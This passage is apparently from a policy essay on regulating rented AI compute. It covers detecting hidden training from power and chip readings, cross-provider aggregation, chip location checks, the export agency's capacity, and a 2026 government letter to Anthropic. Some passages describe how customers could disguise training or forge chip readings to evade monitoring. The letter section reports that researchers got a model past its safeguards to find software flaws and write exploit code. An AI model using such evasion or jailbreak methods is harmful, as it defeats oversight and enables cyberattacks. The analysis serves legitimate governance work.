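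False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than missed training. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the recordings that contained no training. If the same rate applied to whole customers, and 10 of 1,000 customers who claimed only to run models were secretly training them, the software would flag all or nearly all of the 10 and about 30 of the others. About three-quarters of the flagged customers would therefore be innocent.

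Kimpson's system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, continuously monitoring 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A provider could respond only when the system flagged hundreds of chips at once, as it should during large-scale training. It could also ask the customer for an explanation before cutting off access. With a few dozen large customers, false alarms would then lead to one or two awkward conversations rather than many wrongful cut-offs.

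Kimpson's approach depends on good recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings leave out something the customer is allowed to do, the alarm goes off almost constantly, so the mistake is obvious. If forbidden training gets into the recordings, the system can miss later training without warning. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally test the system with known training. The approach suits a customer that runs the same model every day better than a research laboratory whose work changes every week.

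Hiding training is also expensive. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. At that rate, a customer that could have trained its model for $100 million would pay about $190 million to $370 million. It would also have to rent more chips or rent them for longer, which the provider can measure.

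A provider that rents out virtual servers can read the chips itself, but on bare-metal servers it would depend on the customer's software for the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls the software can forge the chip's readings or replay old ones. A bare-metal provider would do better to rely on its own power meters and network equipment.

The distinction between training a model and using it may also stop being a reliable boundary, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), as developers get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Training is also coming to look more like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a language model, the model writes many answers and the developer adjusts it toward the better ones. Writing the answers takes much of the compute, and the chips do the same work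 as when the model answers a customer's questions. A limit on total compute doesn't require anyone to tell training and use apart.

### How much the electricity gives away

Rahman and Tajdari argue that their method protects privacy because it never touches the customer's code, data or model. This is convincing for readings taken once a second, but less so for sensors that take millions of readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals of this kind to recover a model's design and internal numbers. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active.

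A regulator could reduce this risk by collecting less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their software worked almost as well with one reading in 256. Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second from a whole building, which would reveal much less about any one customer. Whole-building readings would also make it harder to tell which customer was training, so the operator would have to check its billing records.

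### What the model is for

Cloud providers can't determine the purpose of a computation by metering it, because the same calculation can serve different purposes. A developer can train a language model before deciding what it will do, sell it to a bank, and later license it to an army.

Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare what they intend to do, and that the provider compare the declaration with the size and type of the job and ask further questions when they don't match. For example, the provider would question a company that says it runs a customer-service chatbot but rents 20,000 chips and shows signs of training a model. But a company that says it is training a translation model, when it is really training a model to write malicious software, could pass all of these checks.

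A provider could learn more by inspecting the customer's code and training data, but this would intrude much more on privacy. The provider would see trade secrets that may be worth more than the rental fee, and often other people's personal information. Heim and colleagues consider routine inspection of this kind unacceptable.

Confidential computing can also, by design, make it impossible for the provider to inspect a customer's work. The customer's code and data stay encrypted until they reach a protected area inside the chip, and the customer keeps the keys. The provider can still see the chip count, the hours and the power use, so it would know if a customer had kept 5,000 chips busy for a month.

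The same technology could help an honest customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest. The chip can sign a statement of which software it ran, and the provider or a regulator can check the signature. A developer might prove that it carried out a required safety test, or that it did not use a certain set of data. Heim and colleagues wrote that, as of 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial data centers. Even a perfect version would prove only what the software did, and a model that passed its safety test could still be sold to a buyer who intends to misuse it.

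The November 2026 rule's exemption for recommendation systems depends on the seller giving BIS a true report. Recommendation systems are also AI models that companies train and run, so detecting training wouldn't expose a false report. The studies of power and chip readings focused mainly on language and image models, so they offer little evidence that a provider could tell a recommendation system from a chatbot.

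### Customers who use several providers

Each provider sees only the use of its own machines, so it may not notice a customer that splits its work among several providers to stay below a limit. Banks face the same problem with customers who split deposits to avoid a report.

Splitting a training run across data centers used to be harder because the chips had to communicate constantly over very fast connections. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), newer training methods need much less communication and make splitting significantly more practical. When developers openly trained the language model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A single provider might notice that a customer was sending large amounts of data to other data centers, but it would struggle to interpret this without knowing what the operators of those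 data centers saw.

The providers therefore have to combine their records. Heim and Egan suggested doing this with private set intersection. In one version, each of two providers scrambles its customers' company registration numbers with a secret key. They swap lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so a shared customer has the same code on both lists, while all the other codes look random.

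Providers can then add up that customer's chips without revealing how many each rents to it. Suppose three providers rent it 400, 300 and 500 H100s. The first adds its 400 to a random number that only it knows, say 7,313, and passes on 7,713. The next adds 300 and passes on 8,013, and the last adds 500 and returns 8,513. The first provider subtracts its random number and gets 1,200. The customer's total is well above 758, even though it rents fewer than that from each provider.

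The method reveals little about anyone else, but two providers learn that they share a customer. Heim and Egan would limit the search to customers close to the threshold. For the regular reports on regional totals, they suggest that information flow only from the companies to the government, which would reduce the risk of competitors using it to coordinate prices.

Adding up a customer's compute across providers fails if the customer uses a different company name at each one, because the codes won't match. The method therefore depends on the ownership checks, and it misses any provider that doesn't take part. A customer with something to hide could go to a small neocloud in a country without such a rule.

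### Customers behind resellers

When a provider sells through a reseller, it has to rely on the reseller's checks of the user, and errors accumulate along the chain. If three companies each get a correct answer nine times out of ten, independently of one another, all three will be correct only about 73 percent of the time.

A provider that can't see a reseller's customers still knows the most compute any of them could be using through that reseller. If the reseller rents 600 H100s, no customer can use more than 600 of the provider's chips through it. A provider could accept small resellers on trust and require large ones to name any customer using more than a set number of chips. Large resellers would then lose some commercial secrecy, and the provider might try to win the named customers for itself.

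### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could supply some of the missing information, starting with their location. A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal can't have traveled more than 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in China. An operator can delay an answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so it is difficult to pretend that a distant chip is nearby.

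In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they can be exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over rentals, had been stuck in the Senate for more than ten months by November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Either bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

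Location checks would help against smuggling but do little about rentals. INF Tech used chips that were in Indonesia, where the operator had said they would be, so a location check would not have shown that the user was in Shanghai.

Even without a law, Nvidia now requires partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system if they want to keep their official status, Tom's Hardware reports. Such a system could alert Nvidia when thousands of chips stop reporting, which might have raised questions about Megaspeed's missing chips sooner. It can't identify a data center's tenants unless the operator also hands over its customer records. Data center owners may not want to share even the basic readings, because Nvidia could learn how busy they are before it negotiates its next sale to them.

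Chips could also measure or limit their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside a chip that would count its computing cycles, so a regulator could read its total use without relying on the owner's bills. Rahman and Tajdari mention a proposal for licensing chips through built-in software. A government could let a license expire if a buyer broke the rules, giving it some of the control over exported chips that a cloud company has over rented ones. Buyers abroad would have good reason to object, since the same feature would let a foreign government shut down their data centers in a dispute.

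All of this requires protection against tampering by the chip's owner. Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards: readings that the owner can't alter, a signature that prevents anyone from replacing the readings or resending old ones, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. They treat building these safeguards into hardware as the main unsolved problem. Millions of chips already in use were sold without them, so a regulator that wants answers soon will have to rely mostly on the providers' records.

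### Which rules a regulator can enforce now

Rules about identity, ownership and amount of compute can be enforced now for large customers, because those customers leave records that an auditor can check afterward. The auditor can read the company register, count the machines and compare the bills with both. Egan and Heim also suggest that a government team do its own spot checks.

Electricity records can support an audit but can't replace it. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts for the chip, its server and its cooling, 758 of them draw about one megawatt. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. At the same rate, that is enough power for about 7,000 H100s. The power figures that Malaysia plans to collect could therefore expose a large undeclared cluster, but one just over the threshold would easily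 go unnoticed in a big data center.

A ban on training that still lets customers run models is harder to enforce. The evidence is strong enough for a provider to question a customer or call in an inspector, but too weak to justify cutting customers off automatically. It is also untested at the scale that matters most.

Rules about what customers may use compute for depend on customers being honest. A signed declaration of purpose has some value, because a customer caught lying can lose its access and face a penalty, and an employee who knows the truth has something specific to report. But a customer that lies carefully has a good chance of getting away with it. A regulator that wants to favor harmless uses should therefore also limit how much compute each customer can use, to limit the damage a lie can do.

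## Whether regulators would decide better

Even if cloud providers have served customers they should have refused, officials might not choose better. They would have to judge the same customers under the same uncertainty, and they have skewed incentives of their own. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been given this job, and its long record on ordinary export licenses gives some idea of how well it would decide.

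### What officials can find out

The best reason to involve the government is its access to secret intelligence about customers, but that intelligence helps only if it reaches the people who decide the case.

BIS reviews license applications together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that these departments could not easily see everything BIS knew about the companies involved. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at Defense and Energy can open, and Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying an application just to start a formal dispute, which gave them access to more information.

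BIS also seldom inspects a buyer before deciding on a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, most of them by officers stationed at American embassies. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped. BIS received about 30,500 applications in 2025, so it made fewer than one advance check for every 500 applications. If a later check finds a problem, BIS can't bring back a chip that has shipped, but a rental can still be ended, so this weakness matters less for rented compute than for most of what BIS licenses.

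Officials in Washington also lack the provider's record of how many chips a customer used and for how long. A good decision about a large rental would need both kinds of information.

### Staff, money and delays

BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million, and its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. But GAO found that more than half of the new posts went to a new office that protects American communications networks and technology from foreign adversaries. The part of BIS that handles licenses had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications per post rose from about 114 to about 174. At the end of fiscal 2024, BIS had 52 vacant posts, and it had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016.

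| | 2013 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
| Average processing time | – | 38 days | 62 days |
| Additions to the Entity List, the trade blacklist | 185 | 465 | 142 |
| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 | 1,840 |

Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed BIS's current leaders for the delays in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, noted that the whole Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also reported heavy turnover at BIS. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, according to BIS's own figures, so nearly all of the slowdown happened under the previous administration. BIS also says that a 43-day government shutdown delayed its work in 2025.

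BIS also points out that its 62-day average is well within the legal limit of 90 days, but that average can understate waits because it covers only applications BIS has finished with. If BIS decided 90 applications in 40 days each and left ten undecided for a year, the published average would be 40 days, while the average wait so far for all 100 applicants would be over 72 days.

Companies describe such a backlog. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association, found applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most of the companies said similar applications used to take one to three months, and only 30 percent thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines. These companies want to sell to China, where caution is easiest to justify. But chip companies also reported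 delays on sales to allies such as Canada and Japan, which caution about China can't explain. Those delays averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

The November 2026 rule should add only about a hundred applications a year, a tiny share of the total, but tracing a data center's tenants and their owners will take longer than reviewing a routine shipment. The first deadline, 17 February 2027, is tight. If BIS takes its average of 62 days, data centers that want to keep large Chinese customers would have to apply by 17 December, four weeks after the rule took effect.

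BIS may get more money, but mostly for enforcement, which would not shorten the queue for licenses. It has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). BIS has already increased enforcement, and it imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024.

### The temptation to refuse

An official may have to explain to Congress why they approved a customer that later caused a disaster, but will probably never hear again about a useful start-up they turned away.

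In the earlier example of a customer that might cause $50 billion in harm, society should refuse access if the chance of harm is 2 percent and grant it if the chance is half a percent. The profit-seeking provider would serve the customer in both cases, and an official who thinks only of the harm would refuse in both, so neither has much reason to find out how likely the harm is.

Delay is even safer for the official, because it has the effect of a refusal but nobody has to sign or defend it. BIS can also return an application without acting on it, as it did with ByteDance's and Alibaba's requests for H200 chips.

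BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, which doesn't suggest that its officials refuse everything, though most of those applications had nothing to do with AI. Who runs the agency seems to matter more than the caution of individual officials. The Biden administration granted over 2,100 licenses involving companies on the Entity List, or about 130 a quarter. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16, or about five a quarter. Its present leaders accuse their predecessors of "rubber-stamping" applications. An applicant's chances depended heavily on when it applied, whichever administration came closer to the right number.

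### Lobbying, trade deals and a share of the sales

Officials can also have reasons to approve too much. By July 2026, BIS had gone nine months without adding anyone to the Entity List, the longest gap since 2008. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. BIS has since listed Megaspeed.

Most of that gap fell during the truce between the United States and China over export restrictions. American carmakers need Chinese magnets, so it could be sensible to trade some security for them. A cloud company has no authority to make such a trade, and some people will count that in the government's favor. But when officials make one, a customer's access depends partly on something unrelated to how dangerous that customer is.

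Decisions that serve private interests are harder to defend. Warren's letter says that BIS gave G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, access to advanced chips without a license after Emirati officials and companies had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. The timing doesn't prove that the investment bought the decision. BIS calls the United Arab Emirates a key military ally and says its chip deal with the country includes strong security conditions.

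The government has also sought a direct share of chip sales. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licenses. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Trump also imposed a 25 percent tariff that January on certain advanced chips entering the United States. This offered a way to collect the money from chips that passed through the country on their way to China.

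The government's 25 percent share of a $1 billion sale would be $250 million. The public's test for granting access should ignore that sum, just as it ignores fines, but the money gives the government a reason to approve sales that fail the test. The charge also applies only to sales, so the government would earn money when chips go to China permanently but nothing when a data center in Malaysia rents the same chips to the same customer, even though the data center could still cut that customer off. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 has limited this incentive, and there is no direct evidence that revenue, rather than diplomacy or Nvidia's arguments, persuaded Trump to allow the sales.

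### Whether BIS has the legal power

BIS told companies in January 2009, and again in 2014, that it did not regulate rentals of computing power, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the agency's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

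Yet in November 2026 BIS maintained that its 2023 rule had covered Chinese companies using more than half of a data center's compute, and said that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. National Law Review complains that this makes the ban retroactive. The ban may cover the sale of servers to Indosat for a single tenant, INF Tech.

BIS can reasonably answer that the old advice was about renting out computing power, while the 2023 rule was about shipping chips. Nobody disputes that sending a chip from California to Malaysia is an export, and export rules have long considered what a buyer will do with the goods. On that view, BIS can refuse a shipment because of who will use the chips, even if it has no power over cloud services themselves.

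The answer is most convincing for new shipments, and less so when chips are already in Malaysia and only the tenant changes. BIS treats that change as a transfer because the end use is different, but doing so comes close to regulating the service itself. BIS's case is weakest for rentals that began before November 2026. Companies had its written advice, the 2023 wording did not mention remote use, and BIS had urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access. BIS may have believed it needed the law only for rentals its 2023 rule didn't cover, but it could have told companies so three years earlier.

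A company that disagrees with a BIS decision will find it hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies. Companies can still argue that BIS acted outside its powers altogether, or defend themselves if BIS penalizes them. Most data center operators would not risk their supply of chips by bringing a test case.

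BIS has also left companies unsure of the law when relaxing a rule. After it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the law firm Pillsbury warned that the rule was still legally in effect, so companies had to decide whether to risk ignoring it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the House bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize violations. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor the Senate version. Neither bill has become law, and both lapse in early January 2027.

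The House and Senate versions differ over which cloud services BIS could control:

| | Bare infrastructure | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | Yes | No | No |
| IAPS's proposed wording | Yes | Yes | No |
| House bill | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes |

IAPS points out that the Senate bill would not cover a Chinese developer that trained the same model on a managed platform. Covering managed platforms would close that gap without regulating email or accounting programs.

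Covering finished software would go much further, because it would let BIS decide who may use an American AI model over the internet, and perhaps many ordinary programs as well. BIS's authority would also depend on which items the law covers. The Senate bill applies to anything on the government's list of controlled goods, software and technology, which is far broader than AI chips. IAPS would keep that list but sees a case for Congress to address AI models explicitly, because officials have already restricted access to them using powers meant for other purposes.

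### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

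The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from its competitors, and reports that they could do the same.

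On 26 June the department let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique over 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

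This is a rare case of a regulator directly cutting off access to advanced AI, though the decision concerned models rather than chips. Officials acted within three days of the release, while Microsoft took 50 days to act on press reports about Unit 8200. A government can evidently stop access quickly, even if it takes months to approve an export.

It is harder to tell whether stopping access was right. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the restriction did little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, who could have used other models, and the public lost nearly three weeks' use of Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. Officials may have known something they couldn't publish, and the pressure did lead to a stronger filter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Outsiders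 can't compare the two accounts because that evaluation hasn't been published.

The process was weak. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, as they do for an ordinary license, and maintained that they didn't need to. According to S&P Global, he declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hold it back. Amazon's researchers may simply have reported a real problem. But a regulator invites suspicion, even when it is right, if it acts on a tip from a company with a stake in the decision and doesn't publish its reasons.

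The legal basis was also doubtful. IAPS notes that the letter relied on rules about foreign military intelligence and restricted sending the models out of the United States. Someone who uses a model over the internet doesn't receive the model, just as a cloud customer doesn't receive the chip.

BIS can now use such letters more widely. WilmerHale notes that the November 2026 rule lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a license to send specified items to certain people or places. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had objected in July that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply to everyone.

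### Why people still prefer a public authority

Supporters of regulation can accept most of these criticisms and still want officials to decide. Only a public rule can assure a careful provider that a rival won't take the customer it refuses. A private letter to one company doesn't do that, which is why Anthropic, after the dispute, asked for laws that apply equally to all leading developers. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

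Officials also have to answer for their choices in ways that cloud companies don't. Kessler had to defend the Anthropic letter to elected representatives, and GAO could review BIS's procedures and publish what was wrong with them. Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. This scrutiny also makes regulators' delays and mistakes easier to see than those of cloud companies. People know that BIS takes 62 days because the agency reports it to Congress, but no large cloud company publishes how many customers it turned away, how long it took or how often it was wrong.

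This kind of accountability is slow, and it works poorly for the foreigners whom the decisions mostly affect. A Malaysian operator can't vote for a new president or expect an American senator to take up its case, but it may still prefer a published American rule to an unwritten condition passed on by an Nvidia salesperson.

### Better ways to decide

Fixed thresholds would answer several of the criticisms. If customers using fewer than a stated number of chips didn't need permission, officials couldn't delay their approval or trade it for something else. Companies would still lobby over the number, but they would do so in public, and any change would apply to everyone. The number will go out of date as chips improve, so BIS could revise it on a fixed date each year. Fixed thresholds work better for chips than for models, because developers and governments have no agreed way to measure how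 serious a flaw in a model's safeguards is.

Deadlines help only if something happens when an official misses one. The law already gives BIS 90 days to decide an application or send it to the president, yet companies report waits of a year or more. Automatic approval would be dangerous for a sale, which nobody can undo, but temporary approval would be much safer for a modest rental, because the provider could cut the customer off if BIS then refused the license. A customer that used 2,000 H100s for 62 days at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold for its most powerful category of models. Customers renting larger clusters should have to wait for a decision. BIS should also count an application that it returns without action as undecided, because otherwise it could meet every deadline by returning applications.

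Appeals against refusals currently go to the head of BIS. An independent panel with security clearances could review the secret evidence and overrule the agency. But it would correct only wrongful refusals, because a customer that gets access has no reason to appeal and the people it might harm don't know about the decision. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can object to an approval, which partly makes up for this, but only if BIS respects the outcome. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licenses without consulting them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and argued that the conditions were redundant or irrelevant.

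Publishing full reasons for each case could expose intelligence sources and trade secrets. BIS could instead publish its criteria and regular totals of how many applications it approved, refused, returned and left waiting. Britain publishes some of this information every quarter. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports that, in its new licensing system, officials closed 66 percent of standard applications within 20 working days and 92 percent within 60. These figures show how many cases took longer, which an average would not. British officials handle a different mix of goods, so the figures don't prove that Britain is more efficient. In 2025, Congress required BIS to report every year on its checks abroad and on license applications involving blacklisted companies, as Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information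 to Congress* (2025) explains. Congress could require that report to cover large compute rentals too.

All of this needs staff, and application fees could pay for them. If 20 specialists cost $250,000 each per year and together handled 100 applications, the fee would be $50,000 per application. Renting 758 H100s, the smallest cluster that exceeds BIS's threshold, costs about $13 million a year at $2 an hour each, so the fee would add about 0.4 percent. Congress would have to change the law first, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars BIS from charging for license applications.

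An agency funded by fees might try to please the companies that pay them, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. The risk is smaller when applicants can't go to another agency and the fee is the same whether the agency approves or rejects them. A 25 percent share of sales, by contrast, gives the government money only if it approves the sales.
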